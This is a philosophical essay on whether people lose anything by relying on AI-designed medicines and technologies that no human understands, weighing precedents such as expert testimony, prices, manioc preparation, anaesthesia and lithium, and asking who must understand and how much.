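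People in the opaque future can still replace their systems, though they can't scrutinise the systems' reasoning. How much freedom they lose depends on how much power the other kinds of control give them. Pettit's slave would be much better off if he could dismiss his master at any time, even if he never knew what his master was thinking. Hadari and Koberda also admit that they know of no way to prove that self-governance has intrinsic value without assuming some other value from the start. They offer several reasons they hope will have broad appeal.

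They think the strongest reason is a duty to future generations, which they call intergenerational epistemic stewardship. Institutions ought to help people flourish, and intellectual life is part of flourishing, so people who want an intellectual life should have real opportunities for one. But people can't prepare for it alone. They learn through something like an apprenticeship, from others who learned the same way. If one generation doesn't pass this learning on, its grandchildren may have the books but nobody to teach them how to think with what they read. So people alive today ought not to destroy the conditions that later generations would need.

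AI gives this duty some urgency because it can do the tasks on which beginners used to train. Hadari and Koberda add that if human traditions disappeared, we couldn't assume that AI systems would later restore them. They argue that some culture must survive in which people can learn to judge, criticise and understand, but they don't conclude that humans must stay at the frontier, or that universities and journals must survive in their present form.

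This may not require keeping every tradition alive. Hardly anyone writes Latin verse, which was once a normal part of an educated European's schooling, but our great-grandparents didn't wrong us by letting it go, because they left us plenty of other things to be good at. A society that kept mathematics, history and astronomy alive but let pharmacology die out might claim to have done its duty in the same way.

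The claim would be less convincing to a girl who wanted to know why medicines work and found that nobody could teach her even what people had once known. Those who gave up the subject made that choice for her before they could ask her. Stewardship gives her society some reason to keep teaching biology after AI has made it useless for finding cures. If she learns enough of it, she might one day explain a pill that nobody before her could. If no human can understand the pill, she will still have learned how her own body works, though not why the pill makes it better.

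## Whether people already live this way, with experts, markets and medicines

Most people who ride in lifts, pay by card and take antibiotics couldn't explain how any of these work, just as Max Weber's tram passengers in 1917 had no idea what made the tram move. They get on well all the same, which suggests that a future of unexplained medicines and power grids might be nothing to regret. We can call this the argument from precedent:

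1. People already live well among things they do not understand.
2. Their lack of understanding is no serious loss.
3. The opaque future would only extend it.
4. So the opaque future would involve no serious loss.

People rely on some things that only experts understand and on others that nobody fully understands. A patient with leukaemia may be unable to explain how imatinib works, but her doctor can. Nobody can fully explain how lithium treats bipolar disorder. In a future where no human understands AI-built solutions, every patient would be in the position of the one taking lithium, so examples of people trusting experts may not be precedents for it.

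### Trusting people who know

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because its carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but life is too short to do so for all of them. He argues that he is still rational to hold them. Similarly, a patient has good reason to believe a cardiologist's diagnosis of her irregular heartbeat if the cardiologist has good evidence for it and she has good reason to think the cardiologist has done the necessary work. She doesn't need to be able to do the tests herself, judge how well someone else did them, or follow the explanation.

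Hardwig goes further and argues that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A patient who read a little about hearts and then made her own diagnosis would replace a well-tested opinion with a crude one. She may raise a good objection, but only someone with the cardiologist's training can tell whether it is good. Asking another doctor doesn't make her independent either, because she then relies on two doctors.

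Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 99-author physics paper about charmed particles, which exist for a tiny fraction of a second. William Bugg, one of the authors, told him that building equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 years of labour, and that about 50 physicists spent perhaps as much again collecting data. Five groups then went through more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 promising events, 47 of which were the kind they wanted. Many of the authors do not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimenters, so none could have revised the theory if the results had required it.

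Hardwig offers two ways to describe this. One is that a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence or even fully understanding what they know. The other is that only the group knows the result, and no single physicist does. He leaves the choice to the reader but insists that a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence.

When an AI designs a pill that no human understands, people can still have good reason to believe that it works. The patient trusts her doctor, the doctor trusts the researchers who ran the trial, and the researchers saw how many people recovered. But if the patient asks why the pill works, neither they nor any other human can tell her.

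Hardwig's argument is a good defence against the charge that people would be irrational to rely on AI-built solutions that no human understands. But a rational choice can still involve a loss. A man with a dangerous infection is right to stay away from his daughter's wedding, but he still loses something by missing it.

### How little people notice

If failing to understand things were a serious loss, we might expect people to notice it more. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil studied how well people judge their own understanding. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes, they taught participants to use a 1-to-7 scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of these, answered a question that required knowing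 the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

People thought they understood the devices better before trying to explain them than afterwards. The psychologist Steven Sloman says in Cook's interview *You Do Not Think Alone* that the average initial rating was around the middle of the scale. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, of film plots, or of procedures such as cooking pasta. According to *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, trying to explain one thing can also show people that they overestimated their understanding of something unrelated. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, adds that laypeople's explanations are coarse and full of gaps, and that scientists may not be so different.

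Part of the reason may be that people confuse what others understand with what they understand themselves. Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016) describes four experiments by Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb, with nearly 700 participants. They read short descriptions of invented phenomena, such as a new kind of glowing rock, with no explanation of how these worked. Some descriptions added that scientists understood the phenomenon, and others that scientists did not. In one experiment, some participants read that scientists understood it but had to keep their knowledge secret. These are the average ratings that people gave their own understanding, on a scale from 1 to 7:

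| Participants | Scientists understand | Scientists understand, but it is secret | Scientists do not understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 2.42 | not tested | 1.79 |
| 106 | 1.93 | 1.77 | 1.63 |
| 257 | 2.10 | not tested | 1.90 |

The group of 257 were explicitly reminded that a description is not an explanation, and the difference remained. In the other experiment, 244 people read that the phenomena were either easy or hard to understand. Sloman and Rabb reasoned that people would feel less pressure to claim they understood something hard, but the effect was the same for both. *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, by Fullerton, Sloman and Chan, reports the predicted pattern in China too.

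The effect is small, and nobody in these experiments felt they understood much. Even so, it weakens one possible defence of the second premise, namely that people are content with unexplained devices and so can't be missing anything important. If people feel they half understand a fridge, partly because they know that engineers understand it, their contentment is poor evidence of how they would feel if they knew that nobody understood it.

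People in the opaque future might not feel the difference, though. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may think they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system. If so, people in that future could feel as well informed as we do, and we would learn even less from their contentment.

Most of us are not upset to discover that we can't explain how a zip works. This supports the second premise, since it is some evidence that one person's ignorance of zips matters very little, at least while the people who make zips understand them.

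### Pencils and prices

Leonard Read, an American campaigner for free markets, pointed out in his essay *I, Pencil* (1958) that no single person knows how to make a pencil. Loggers cut the cedar, miners dig the graphite, and others make the lacquer, brass and rubber. Still others make the saws the loggers use and grow the coffee they drink. Read concluded that nobody needs to direct all this work.

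The pencil shows how much people can do without any one of them understanding the whole. The miner knows how to get graphite out of the ground, the chemist knows why the lacquer dries, and together everyone involved could explain the pencil. That makes it more like the physics paper than like a future of AI-built solutions that no human understands.

Prices are a closer parallel. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that prices let people respond to facts they don't know. Suppose tin becomes scarce. Manufacturers don't need to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a valuable new use for tin. They see that it costs more and use less of it, and sellers of substitutes get more orders and produce more. Nobody can fully explain the price of tin, because it depends on thousands of facts about particular places and moments that no official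 could collect in full.

Yet economists can explain how prices work in general, as Hayek did. They can say what will probably happen to the price of tin if a mine closes, and why. Similarly, meteorologists understand cold fronts even though they can't follow every step of a weather simulation. In a future that relied on AI solutions no human understood, people wouldn't have even this kind of general explanation.

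Prices are a better precedent if we go back further. People bought and sold things for thousands of years before anyone had a decent theory of why prices rise and fall. A merchant in ancient Athens could make a good living and run an honest business without one. But he knew why he had raised his own prices, so people still understood their own parts of the market. An AI-designed power grid might have no parts that any human understood in that way.

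### Manioc, ether and lithium

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter manioc, a root that releases cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash it to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid to make a drink, but leave the solids for two more days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, but enough cyanide could remain to damage people's health over many years. By then it would be very hard to connect the illness with the food.

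A Tukanoan woman who relied on her own judgment might reasonably drop the steps that seemed to do nothing. This would save her hours of work every day, but it would slowly poison her family while they still looked healthy. She does better to copy her mother, who copied her own mother. This resembles Hardwig's advice to trust people who know, except that nobody in the chain ever had the evidence. The method is reliable because people kept the habits that worked, even though they could not say why they worked.

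People who don't know the reason for a practice may not know which parts of it to keep when they move or their circumstances change. Portuguese traders took manioc to Africa without the Tukanoans' methods, and Henrich notes that cyanide poisoning is still a serious problem there centuries later. O'Madagain and Tomasello (2022), in *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, argue that at some point humans began to choose practices for the reasons behind them, not just because the practices were common or seemed successful. They credit this habit with much of the rapid innovation of the last 12,000 years or so. This is a strong reason to value explanations for their practical benefits, but a warning about cyanide from an AI system would have been just as useful to the traders as an explanation.

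Doctors also use treatments that no one fully understands. In 1846 the dentist William Morton gave a patient ether for an operation in Boston, and surgeons in Europe were using it within months. Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Charles Overton independently found that anaesthetics that dissolve better in oil tend to be stronger. This helped people predict how strong a new anaesthetic would be, but it didn't explain how anaesthetics put patients to sleep. Researchers have since identified proteins in nerve cells that the drugs act on, but they still disagree about how this causes loss of consciousness. Heidari and Mohseni cite anaesthesia and lithium as treatments that doctors were right to use before anyone could fully explain them.

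These medicines are real precedents for living with AI-built solutions that no human understands, because no human could explain how they worked. They also support the second premise, at least for patients. A woman who had her appendix out under ether in 1900 benefited greatly, and it would be odd to say that her life went worse because her surgeon couldn't explain how the ether worked.

### A wheel that got faster

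The manioc case suggests that people can improve a technique over generations without understanding it. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this with students in Lille, who tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as quickly as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide to any of 12 positions, which allowed 20,736 arrangements. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries, then passed on the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next student in the chain. After their tries, the students predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

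On their last try, the students who were first in their chains reached an average speed of 123.6 metres an hour. Those who were fifth averaged 145.7, and the maximum possible was about 154. But average scores on the test hardly changed, going from 4.60 to 4.47 out of 10.

In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory of the wheel for the next person. This made no clear difference to the wheels' speeds. A wheel goes faster if its weights are close to the hub, and if they are off-centre so that it tips forward at the start. Students who inherited a theory about only one of these effects understood that one better and the other worse, probably because they stopped trying the arrangements that would have taught them about the other effect.

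A team in Lyon led by François Osiurak challenged the result in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, after noticing a possible flaw in the test. Students could choose "no difference" for any pair, but this was never the right answer, so anyone who assumed that all three answers were equally common would lose about a third of the marks. The team rebuilt the wheel, wrote two new tests of 24 questions without that option, and added a comparison group with no experience of the wheel. This time, people's understanding improved along with the wheel's speed.

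Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, repeated the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains. The wheels again got faster, while scores on the original ten-pair test rose only slightly and were unrelated to wheel speed. But the researchers also marked each person's written theory out of 4, and these marks rose over the first four generations and were higher for people who built faster wheels. They conclude that the original test was flawed because it asked people to compare wheels when they had been practising building them.

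So the students in Lille may have learned more than their scores showed. That doesn't mean better understanding made the wheels faster, since someone who inherits a fast wheel also has better evidence for a theory of how it works. Derex and colleagues had claimed only that a technology can improve without a matching improvement in understanding, not that reasoning plays no part. A later review, *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, still accepts that people can improve a technology in this way by copying whatever works best.

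The comparison group in Lyon may be the most interesting part of these experiments for a future of AI-built solutions that no one understands. According to Högberg and colleagues, people who worked with the wheel came to understand it better than people who did not, even when they inherited nothing from anyone else. Someone who spends her life preparing manioc or giving ether probably learns a good deal about it, even if she never learns the chemistry. If AI systems do all the trial and error, people will be more like those who never worked with the wheel.

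### How far the precedents reach

The cases differ in who could explain them, both when people first relied on them and today:

| What people rely on | Could humans explain it at first? | Can humans explain it now? |
|---|---|---|
| The physics result and the pencil | Yes, between them | Yes, between them |
| Prices | No | In general, but not in every detail |
| Preparing manioc | No | Yes |
| Anaesthesia | No | Partly |
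| Lithium | No | Partly |

In every case where people began with no explanation, they now have at least part of one. The third premise, that a future of opaque AI solutions only extends what people already live with, therefore leaves out two large changes. Unexplained things would become normal instead of exceptional, and they might never be explained.

Today's gaps in understanding are also surrounded by things that people do understand. An anaesthetist can't fully explain why her patient loses consciousness, but she knows how the lungs take up the gas, why his blood pressure is falling and what the surgeon is about to do. Hospital staff can't fully explain how lithium works, but they can explain most of the other drugs they use. Living with isolated gaps like these tells us little about what it would be like to understand none of the things we rely on.

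A defender of the argument from precedent could reply that for most of history, the gaps in people's understanding were larger than the part they could explain, as they were for the Tukanoans and the farmer in 1400, and that if people could live good lives then, they could do so again. This is the best version of the argument, and pointing out that modern people understand a lot does not answer it.

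### Asking the expert

Heidari and Mohseni consider the objection that relying on AI is nothing new because science has always relied on trust. They reply that when people depend on a human expert, someone in the community still understands the result, and others can question and challenge her and hold her to account. If an AI system produces a result that no human understands, there is no such person. They don't rule out that future AI systems could be members of the community, but they note that today's systems have no reputation at stake in their claims and that nobody can discipline them like a colleague.

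Being able to question an expert may be less useful than it sounds. If Hardwig is right, a patient can ask her cardiologist anything but can't judge the answers, though she might catch an obvious fraud. Her main protection is that other cardiologists can question the same doctor, and Hardwig thinks they will detect a colleague who is biased or dishonest. So a patient benefits from living among many people who understand hearts, even if she never asks a question herself.

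Another objection is that scientists have often lost understanding before. Most physicists couldn't derive the theory behind their instruments, and most researchers leave their statistics to software whose calculations they couldn't do by hand. Heidari and Mohseni answer that when researchers stopped doing these things, the understanding usually passed to other people, such as specialists, toolmakers and teachers. A biologist who has forgotten how a statistical test works can ask a statistician. When an AI system takes over a task, there may be no human who has the understanding that used to go with it.

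Heidari and Mohseni add that earlier tools took over particular steps and left people to judge the results. Even the computer that checked the four-colour theorem followed a strategy that people had designed. AI can also take over the checking and criticism that would otherwise have helped people find its mistakes. As a result, they expect understanding to fade gradually, until people can no longer analyse the knowledge they rely on.

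These replies work well against examples like the pencil and the physics paper, but they don't work against manioc or ether. The Tukanoans had no expert who could explain the cyanide, and they hadn't relied on a toolmaker or teacher to understand it for them, because nobody had ever understood it.

### When to overrule a machine

If AI systems are more accurate than experts, perhaps people should simply defer to them. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls the strict version of this idea AI preemptionism. It holds that once someone has good reason to think an AI system is more reliable than she is, its answer should replace her own reasons rather than just add to them. The idea comes from work on human authorities, including that of Linda Zagzebski, who also thinks people can't get understanding from testimony. The two views are consistent, since someone who defers in this way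 may gain a true belief without understanding why it is true.

The case for deferring depends on track records. Suppose an AI system gives the right yes-or-no diagnosis for 95 patients in 100, a doctor does so for 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average they will disagree about 23 patients, and the system will be right about 19 of them. The doctor will get 95 right if she always follows the system, 80 if she always follows her own view, and about 87 if she overrules the system in half of the disagreements.

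Now suppose she overrules the system only four times, when she knows something about the patient that it has not taken into account, and she is right three times. She then gets 97 cases right, which is better than either could do alone, but she has to know which four cases to pick.

Lange rejects preemptionism for similar reasons. A user may assume that a very accurate system already accounts for everything she knows. A human expert may hesitate or contradict herself when a question is beyond her knowledge, but an AI system gives fewer signs that something is wrong. And a doctor who sets aside her own reasons to accept an unexplained verdict gets no other reasons to replace them.

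He thinks people should normally defer to a system with a good record, but should hold back or think again in four situations:

- the question lies outside the area in which people have tested the system
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same mistakes
- an equally reliable human or AI system disagrees
- the user has reasons of her own that the system has probably not considered.

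This is sensible advice for a doctor today, though she would find it hard to follow in the opaque future. She could still look up where people had tested the system and how often it had failed. But no human would be reliable enough to count as a rival authority, and although she might know a lot about her patient, she would have little idea which facts mattered. She would defer nearly every time, much as a strict preemptionist would want.

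Lange hopes his approach will keep experts from losing their skills. Preserving those skills is a good reason for people to keep studying medicine, but only as long as AI systems make mistakes that a doctor could catch.

### Depending without a master

Hadari and Koberda worry that reliable AI systems could become something like Pettit's kind master, a danger they call epistemic domination. To avoid it, they argue, a community needs epistemic self-governance, which means its members can decide which questions to investigate, how to judge the answers, what those answers mean and what to commit themselves to. They can depend on others for nearly everything as long as they govern how they do so.

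AI systems may differ from some of the precedents by putting people under the power of a single decision-maker. Nobody owns the Tukanoans' recipe or could change it at will. A market can ruin people, but in Hayek's example they don't have to fear any one person's whim. An AI system that decided which medicines everyone took would be more like a master, and so would a company that controlled the system.

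Doctors are a closer comparison, because they already have this kind of power over patients who can't judge what they say. Societies limit that power with second opinions, licences and courts. These protect patients who don't understand medicine, but they depend on other people who do. A court, for example, has to hear from other surgeons to decide whether a surgeon was careless. If no human understood an AI's solutions, courts and regulators could look only at results.

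Even so, people in the opaque future can replace their systems, much as a patient can leave her doctor, so most of what makes domination bad is missing. Hadari and Koberda would still say that people lose some self-governance when nobody can judge an answer by its reasoning, but that loss is smaller than the loss from having a master.

### If nothing could go wrong

Most replies to the argument from precedent are about preventing mistakes. People question experts, hold them to account, check their work and sometimes overrule them because experts can be wrong. If AI systems that no one understands were as safe as systems that people do understand, and people knew it, these replies would give no reason to prefer a future with one kind over a future with the other. The worry about domination doesn't depend on mistakes, but it is mainly about who has control.

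One reply, which would still hold in a safe future, is that when a patient today can't explain imatinib, other people can. Someone who thinks it is good in itself that human beings understand how their medicines work can accept this arrangement and still object to one in which nobody understands them. Examples like the pencil and the 99 physicists are therefore no evidence against that view.

Manioc, ether and lithium are harder to dismiss, because people lived well with them even though nobody could explain why they worked. But people can live well and still lack something good. Most people in history never heard an orchestra and many of them had excellent lives, yet nobody concludes from this that music is worthless or that losing the last orchestra wouldn't matter.

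The music comparison assumes that understanding is worth having in itself, which a hedonist denies. To test the second premise without assuming this, imagine that AI systems have found a better drug than lithium and a test that shows which patients will respond to it. Doctors stop prescribing lithium. Ten years later, a researcher works out how lithium helped people. Her discovery cures nobody, and she and her colleagues get no more pleasure from it than from a good holiday.

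Someone who thinks it is good to learn how lithium works, even if the explanation helps no patient, must accept that not knowing was a loss during the decades when lithium was a mystery, even if the loss was small and patients never felt it. Someone who sees nothing good in that explanation will say the same about every other explanation that nobody needs. They will then see no loss in relying on AI solutions that no human understands, but they would have reached that conclusion without precedents like lithium.

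## Who must understand, how much, and whether being able to is enough

Someone who thinks it is good for a researcher to learn how lithium works, even when no patient needs the drug, still has to say how many people should know. Would it matter if she told no one? If she died before publishing, would it be enough that others could learn it from her notes? There are many possible futures between one where people understand their medicines and one where no human does. In the cases below, an AI system has designed a safe and reliable heart drug. The drug works equally well in all of them, but people understand less of it with each case.

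| Who can explain the drug | What a doctor can tell a patient who asks why it works |
|---|---|
| Thousands of experts | "I can explain it, or find you someone who can." |
| One person | "There is one woman who knows." |
| Nobody, but anyone could learn | "Nobody has studied it, but the explanation is in the library." |
| Nobody, except in a simplified form | "Here is a simple version that leaves a lot out." |
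| Nobody, and no human ever could | "I can only tell you that it works." |

### From many experts to one

Suppose 10,000 pharmacologists can explain the drug, and over the years all but one die. Relying on a single expert would normally be dangerous, since that person can fall ill or make mistakes, but this drug is safe whether or not anyone understands it. Whether people have lost anything else depends on who benefits from understanding.

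Understanding might be good for each person who has it, as friendship is. It might also be good for humanity that at least one person understands, much as people are proud that somebody has walked on the Moon. Call the value to each person *v* and the value to humanity *V*. If *n* people understand the drug, and *n* is at least one, then:

total value = *V* + *n* × *v*

Going from 10,000 experts to one loses 9,999 × *v*, and losing the last expert loses *V* + *v*. If *V* were zero, losing the last expert would be no worse than losing any of the others. Most people would probably find it much worse, which suggests that they care about *V*. But they may just like that a curious patient can still ask the last expert.

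That reason disappears if she is a hermit who never speaks to anyone. In *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), a written conversation, the mathematicians Thomas Koberda and Alex Kontorovich come close to disagreeing about such a person. Kontorovich says mathematics is valuable only insofar as it exists in human brains, a condition the hermit meets. Koberda says it has to be part of human mathematical life, which arguably leaves her out. Heidari and Mohseni would say that the community has already lost its understanding of the drug, because she doesn't share what she knows and won't pass it on.

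### When nobody has learned but anyone could

Now suppose the last expert dies but leaves a clear textbook. A good student could learn how the drug works in three years, but no student ever does.

In *Science as a Vocation* (1917), the sociologist Max Weber thought modern life already depended on the possibility of learning such things. He gave the example of tram passengers, who could ride without knowing how the tram worked. He thought people in societies without such technology knew far more about their own tools. Modern people, he said, have the "knowledge or belief" that they could find out how anything around them works whenever they wished, so they see no mysterious forces at work and feel no need for magic. He called this the disenchantment of the world.

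Weber's passengers could ask an engineer, but nobody understands the drug in our example. If people could learn how the drug works but nobody does, does that possibility have any value?

Being able to understand might be valuable as a freedom. The philosopher John Locke imagined a man who wakes up in a locked room with someone he has been longing to see. He is glad to stay and never tries the door. His evening would go no better if the door were unlocked, but many people would still prefer that it were. Similarly, a patient who never reads about how her medicine works still has the freedom to find out, which she would lack if no human could understand it.

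But how much a freedom matters depends largely on what people could do with it. Nobody minds that we can no longer find out how many blades of grass grew on a certain lawn in 1850. If the freedom to learn about the drug matters more, that is probably because understanding the drug would be worth more. Anyone who thinks so should be disappointed that nobody opens the book. Kontorovich imagines AI systems writing thousands of stories that are as moving as the Harry Potter books but that no human ever reads, and asks what the point would be. Koberda grants that an unread theorem has potential value, but thinks people realise this value only when they take the theorem up again.

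Weber's phrase "knowledge or belief" also covers both people who could look up an explanation and people who only believe they could. Suppose a fire destroyed the only copy of the textbook on the day the expert died, and nobody ever noticed. Patients would still believe they could look up the explanation, and their lives would be no different. Some people would still prefer the book to exist, if only to make the patients' belief true, but this is hard to feel strongly about.

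In practice, a subject that anyone can learn rarely goes unstudied forever. If one in a million people in a world of 10 billion became curious enough to read the textbook, 10,000 people would understand the drug, as many as at the start.

Lack of time could prevent this if there were very many drugs. Kontorovich estimates that absorbing a deep piece of difficult mathematics usually takes three to five years of hard work. If drugs were as hard to understand, someone with a 45-year career could master nine to 15 of them. She could come to understand any drug she chose, but not most of them.

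A lack of teachers could also prevent people from understanding. Koberda worries that if mathematical culture broke down over a few decades, people might never be able to recover it. AI systems could teach instead, but Kontorovich thinks most people who want to learn deep mathematics will want to learn it from other people. His main evidence is that Zoom lessons were unpopular during the Covid pandemic. If he is right, many people will not learn from AI systems even though they could.

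### What a simplified account can give

Suppose instead that the drug's full workings are too complicated for anyone to follow, but an AI system can give people a simplified account. This account leaves out most of the chemistry, and some of it is not strictly true.

Such an account could still be a good one. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, Elgin (2022) argues that deliberately inaccurate models can show scientists things that the whole truth would hide. One of her examples, taken from the philosopher Angela Potochnik, is water dripping from a tap. As a drop breaks off, its shape and speed change continuously, and a full description would have to include gravity, the size of the nozzle and much else. Just before the break, the water is much longer than it is wide, so the model treats it as a vertical line and ignores gravity, which makes no difference at that point. This leaves a one-dimensional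 problem that people can solve, and the solution shows why different liquids have the same shape when they break into drops.

Potochnik thinks scientists rely on idealised models because nature is complicated and human minds are limited. Elgin thinks this undervalues the models. Someone who could calculate every detail of every drop might still fail to notice that gravity was irrelevant, or that different liquids followed the same pattern. Elgin writes in *Models in Scientific Understanding* that even an omniscient God would do well to use idealised models to understand the patterns in how fluids move. Other philosophers doubt that the false assumptions themselves add any understanding, but they can still accept that someone who is good at using the model understands something about drops.

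If Elgin is right, people who have a good simplified account of the heart drug may have lost very little. But a good simplified account may not exist. The model of the drop works because what it leaves out doesn't affect the result. A power grid, by contrast, might run well because of ten thousand settings that each help a little. An account that mentioned five of them would leave out nearly everything that matters. A cleverer species couldn't find a good simplified account either, because there would be no simple pattern to find.

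Even a good model is useful for only some questions. Elgin notes that scientists can treat gas molecules as perfect spheres to explain how a gas behaves as a whole, but they can't use that model to predict what any particular molecule will do. Similarly, a doctor might understand why the drug helps most patients but not why it failed to help one of hers.

### Telling understanding from the feeling of it

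People may also be satisfied with a simplified account that is badly wrong. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) warned early on that AI tools could make scientists believe they understand the world better than they do. Messeri and Crockett feared a phase of science "in which we produce more but understand less".

More recent papers suggest how language models might encourage this. Many models write out a "chain of thought", a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that users take these steps for an explanation of how the model reached its answer. The steps may not match what the model did, and users often see only a summary written by a smaller model. The paper also cites evidence that people may trust an AI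 system more when it gives what looks like an explanation, even if its content is random. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) uses the word "epistemia" for what happens when plausible language replaces judgement, so that people feel they know something without having judged it.

These papers mainly offer arguments, but Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people learned to use a new programming library (a collection of ready-made code). Those who had AI help later understood the concepts less well and were worse at finding errors, and they did not finish significantly faster. This is evidence that AI help can reduce understanding, but it doesn't show that people failed to notice they understood less. The studies in which people overrated their understanding of zips and can openers are better evidence that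 people miss gaps in their understanding, though those studies did not involve AI.

We can tell understanding from the mere feeling of it by asking people "what if" questions that the explanation did not answer. Suppose two doctors have heard an AI system's account of the heart drug. Each rates her own understanding and then, without AI help, answers 20 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the drug would still work if a chemist removed a certain part of the molecule, or whether it would help a patient who lacks a certain protein. Researchers then check the answers by experiment. A doctor who guessed every answer would get about ten right, and would get 17 or more only about once in 800 attempts. If both doctors rated their understanding at six out of seven, but one got 17 right and the other got ten, the second probably had little more than the feeling of understanding.

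A high score isn't quite enough, because people can learn to make good predictions from experience, as doctors did when they learned to give lithium safely. A third doctor, who knows the drug's record but has never heard the account, should answer the same questions. If she does as well as the best of the others, the account may have added nothing. The doctors should also have to say when the account would stop being accurate, because someone who has only a comforting story will find that hard. Elgin notes that the simplified model of the drop helps people see why the pattern holds for some liquids and where it stops.

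Koberda and Kontorovich recommend a less formal test, in which mathematicians explain their work aloud and answer questions about it. Kontorovich thinks a few minutes of a job talk are enough to expose someone who has not done the work. But both admit that listeners may favour people who are confident or speaking their native language. Comparing a person's predictions with experiments avoids this bias, and would work even for the last living expert on a drug, whose explanations nobody else could judge.

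### When no human could follow any account

In the most extreme case, no account that a human could follow would pass this test. Koberda and Kontorovich discuss a milder possibility, the "Solved Axiom", in which AI alone can solve any problem that people and AI can solve together. Kontorovich doesn't expect this to be true in the foreseeable future but accepts it for the sake of argument. Both also suppose that the AI explains its work better than any person could, so people might still understand much of what it found.

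Hadari and Koberda use the same name for their bleaker future, in which even a superintelligent teacher could not help people follow the newest mathematics. They reason that there may be no practical limit to the mathematics left to discover, while people have limited time and ability. Some results may therefore depend on chains of ideas too long for anyone to follow in a lifetime. Humphreys might have called such mathematics essentially opaque to humans.

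Suppose a result depended on 30 difficult pieces of mathematics and each took four years to learn. One person would need 120 years, but 30 people could each learn one piece in four years. People or AI systems might also find a shorter route, as they did within days for the Riemann hypothesis. The result would be beyond humanity as a whole only if people could not divide the work of understanding it and no shorter or simpler account kept the ideas that made it work.

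In "Catching crumbs from the table", published in *Nature* in 2000, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang imagined what human scientists might do if they fell far behind. He later renamed the story "The Evolution of Human Science", according to Black Gate's *Birthday Reviews*. It takes the form of an editorial in a scientific journal that last received original research 25 years earlier. Genetically altered "metahumans" now do the research and share it directly between their brains. When they translate their findings into human language, even the most brilliant humans are puzzled.

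Human scientists have therefore turned to interpretation. Some decipher metahuman papers, and others study metahuman devices to learn the physics behind them. Another group is trying to work out what a particle collider under the Gobi Desert is doing from the neutrinos it gives off, which they detect with a metahuman device whose workings they don't understand.

These scientists do make progress. Experiments have confirmed one interpretation of ten-year-old metahuman papers on genetics, so humans can eventually understand at least some of the work. Hadari and Koberda mention a less hopeful novel, Stanisław Lem's *Solaris*, in which scientists spend decades cataloguing the behaviour of an intelligent ocean but learn almost nothing about why it behaves that way.

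In Chiang's story, critics compare the interpreters to Native Americans researching how to smelt bronze when they could already get steel tools from Europeans. The editorial replies that interpretation adds to human knowledge and that humans may find uses for metahuman discoveries that metahumans themselves have overlooked. Someone who thinks understanding is valuable in itself doesn't need the second reply. People who worked out how to smelt bronze would have understood something about metals, even if they never made a bronze tool.

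Perhaps people lose nothing by lacking an understanding that no human could have. Being unable to do algebra doesn't make a dog unlucky. If the only explanation of a theorem is beyond human minds, people may wish they could follow it, but nothing they could have done would have let them understand why the theorem is true.

AI systems may be able to design two equally good drugs, one that people can understand and one that they can't. Choosing the incomprehensible drug would then deprive people of an explanation they could have had. If understanding has any value in itself, a society that could have either drug at the same cost would have a reason to choose the one it could understand. If only the incomprehensible drug worked, patients would have to give up the cure to avoid depending on something they could not understand, and few would want to.

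### Whether an AI system's own understanding would count

In Chiang's story, somebody understands the new science, though no ordinary human does. AI systems may likewise understand the drugs they design. If so, would it matter that people did not?

Some researchers doubt that AI systems can understand anything. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that language models continue patterns in text and do not form beliefs or models of the world. Yet a system that could only sound plausible could not have found a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If understanding is the set of abilities Alison Hills describes, an AI system that could explain its drug and answer new questions about it would understand the drug.

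Hadari and Koberda think understanding takes more than well-organised information, because it has to be *about* something. They leave open whether AI systems have or could develop this sort of understanding. They also doubt that today's chatbots are single agents. A chatbot may seem consistent to one user, but its conversations with all its users don't form one coherent life, so it is unclear what would be doing the understanding.

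Heidari and Mohseni consider the objection that AI systems could be members of the scientific community, so that their understanding would count as part of the community's. They point out that communities decide whom to admit and whom to hold responsible, and that these decisions have changed before. If future AI systems could answer for their claims as scientists do, Heidari and Mohseni think it would be hard to exclude them. But they argue that humans would still need to understand, because science serves human ends, and understanding serves those ends only when humans have it.

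This is a good reply to someone who asks what human science is for, but not to someone who thinks understanding is good whoever has it. Heidari and Mohseni's own intrinsic rationale, that understanding is an achievement valuable in its own right, doesn't mention humans, and it's unclear why the value of such an achievement should depend on who achieved it. They limit their argument to human ends, and say that whether science should one day serve AI systems' own ends is beyond the scope of their paper.

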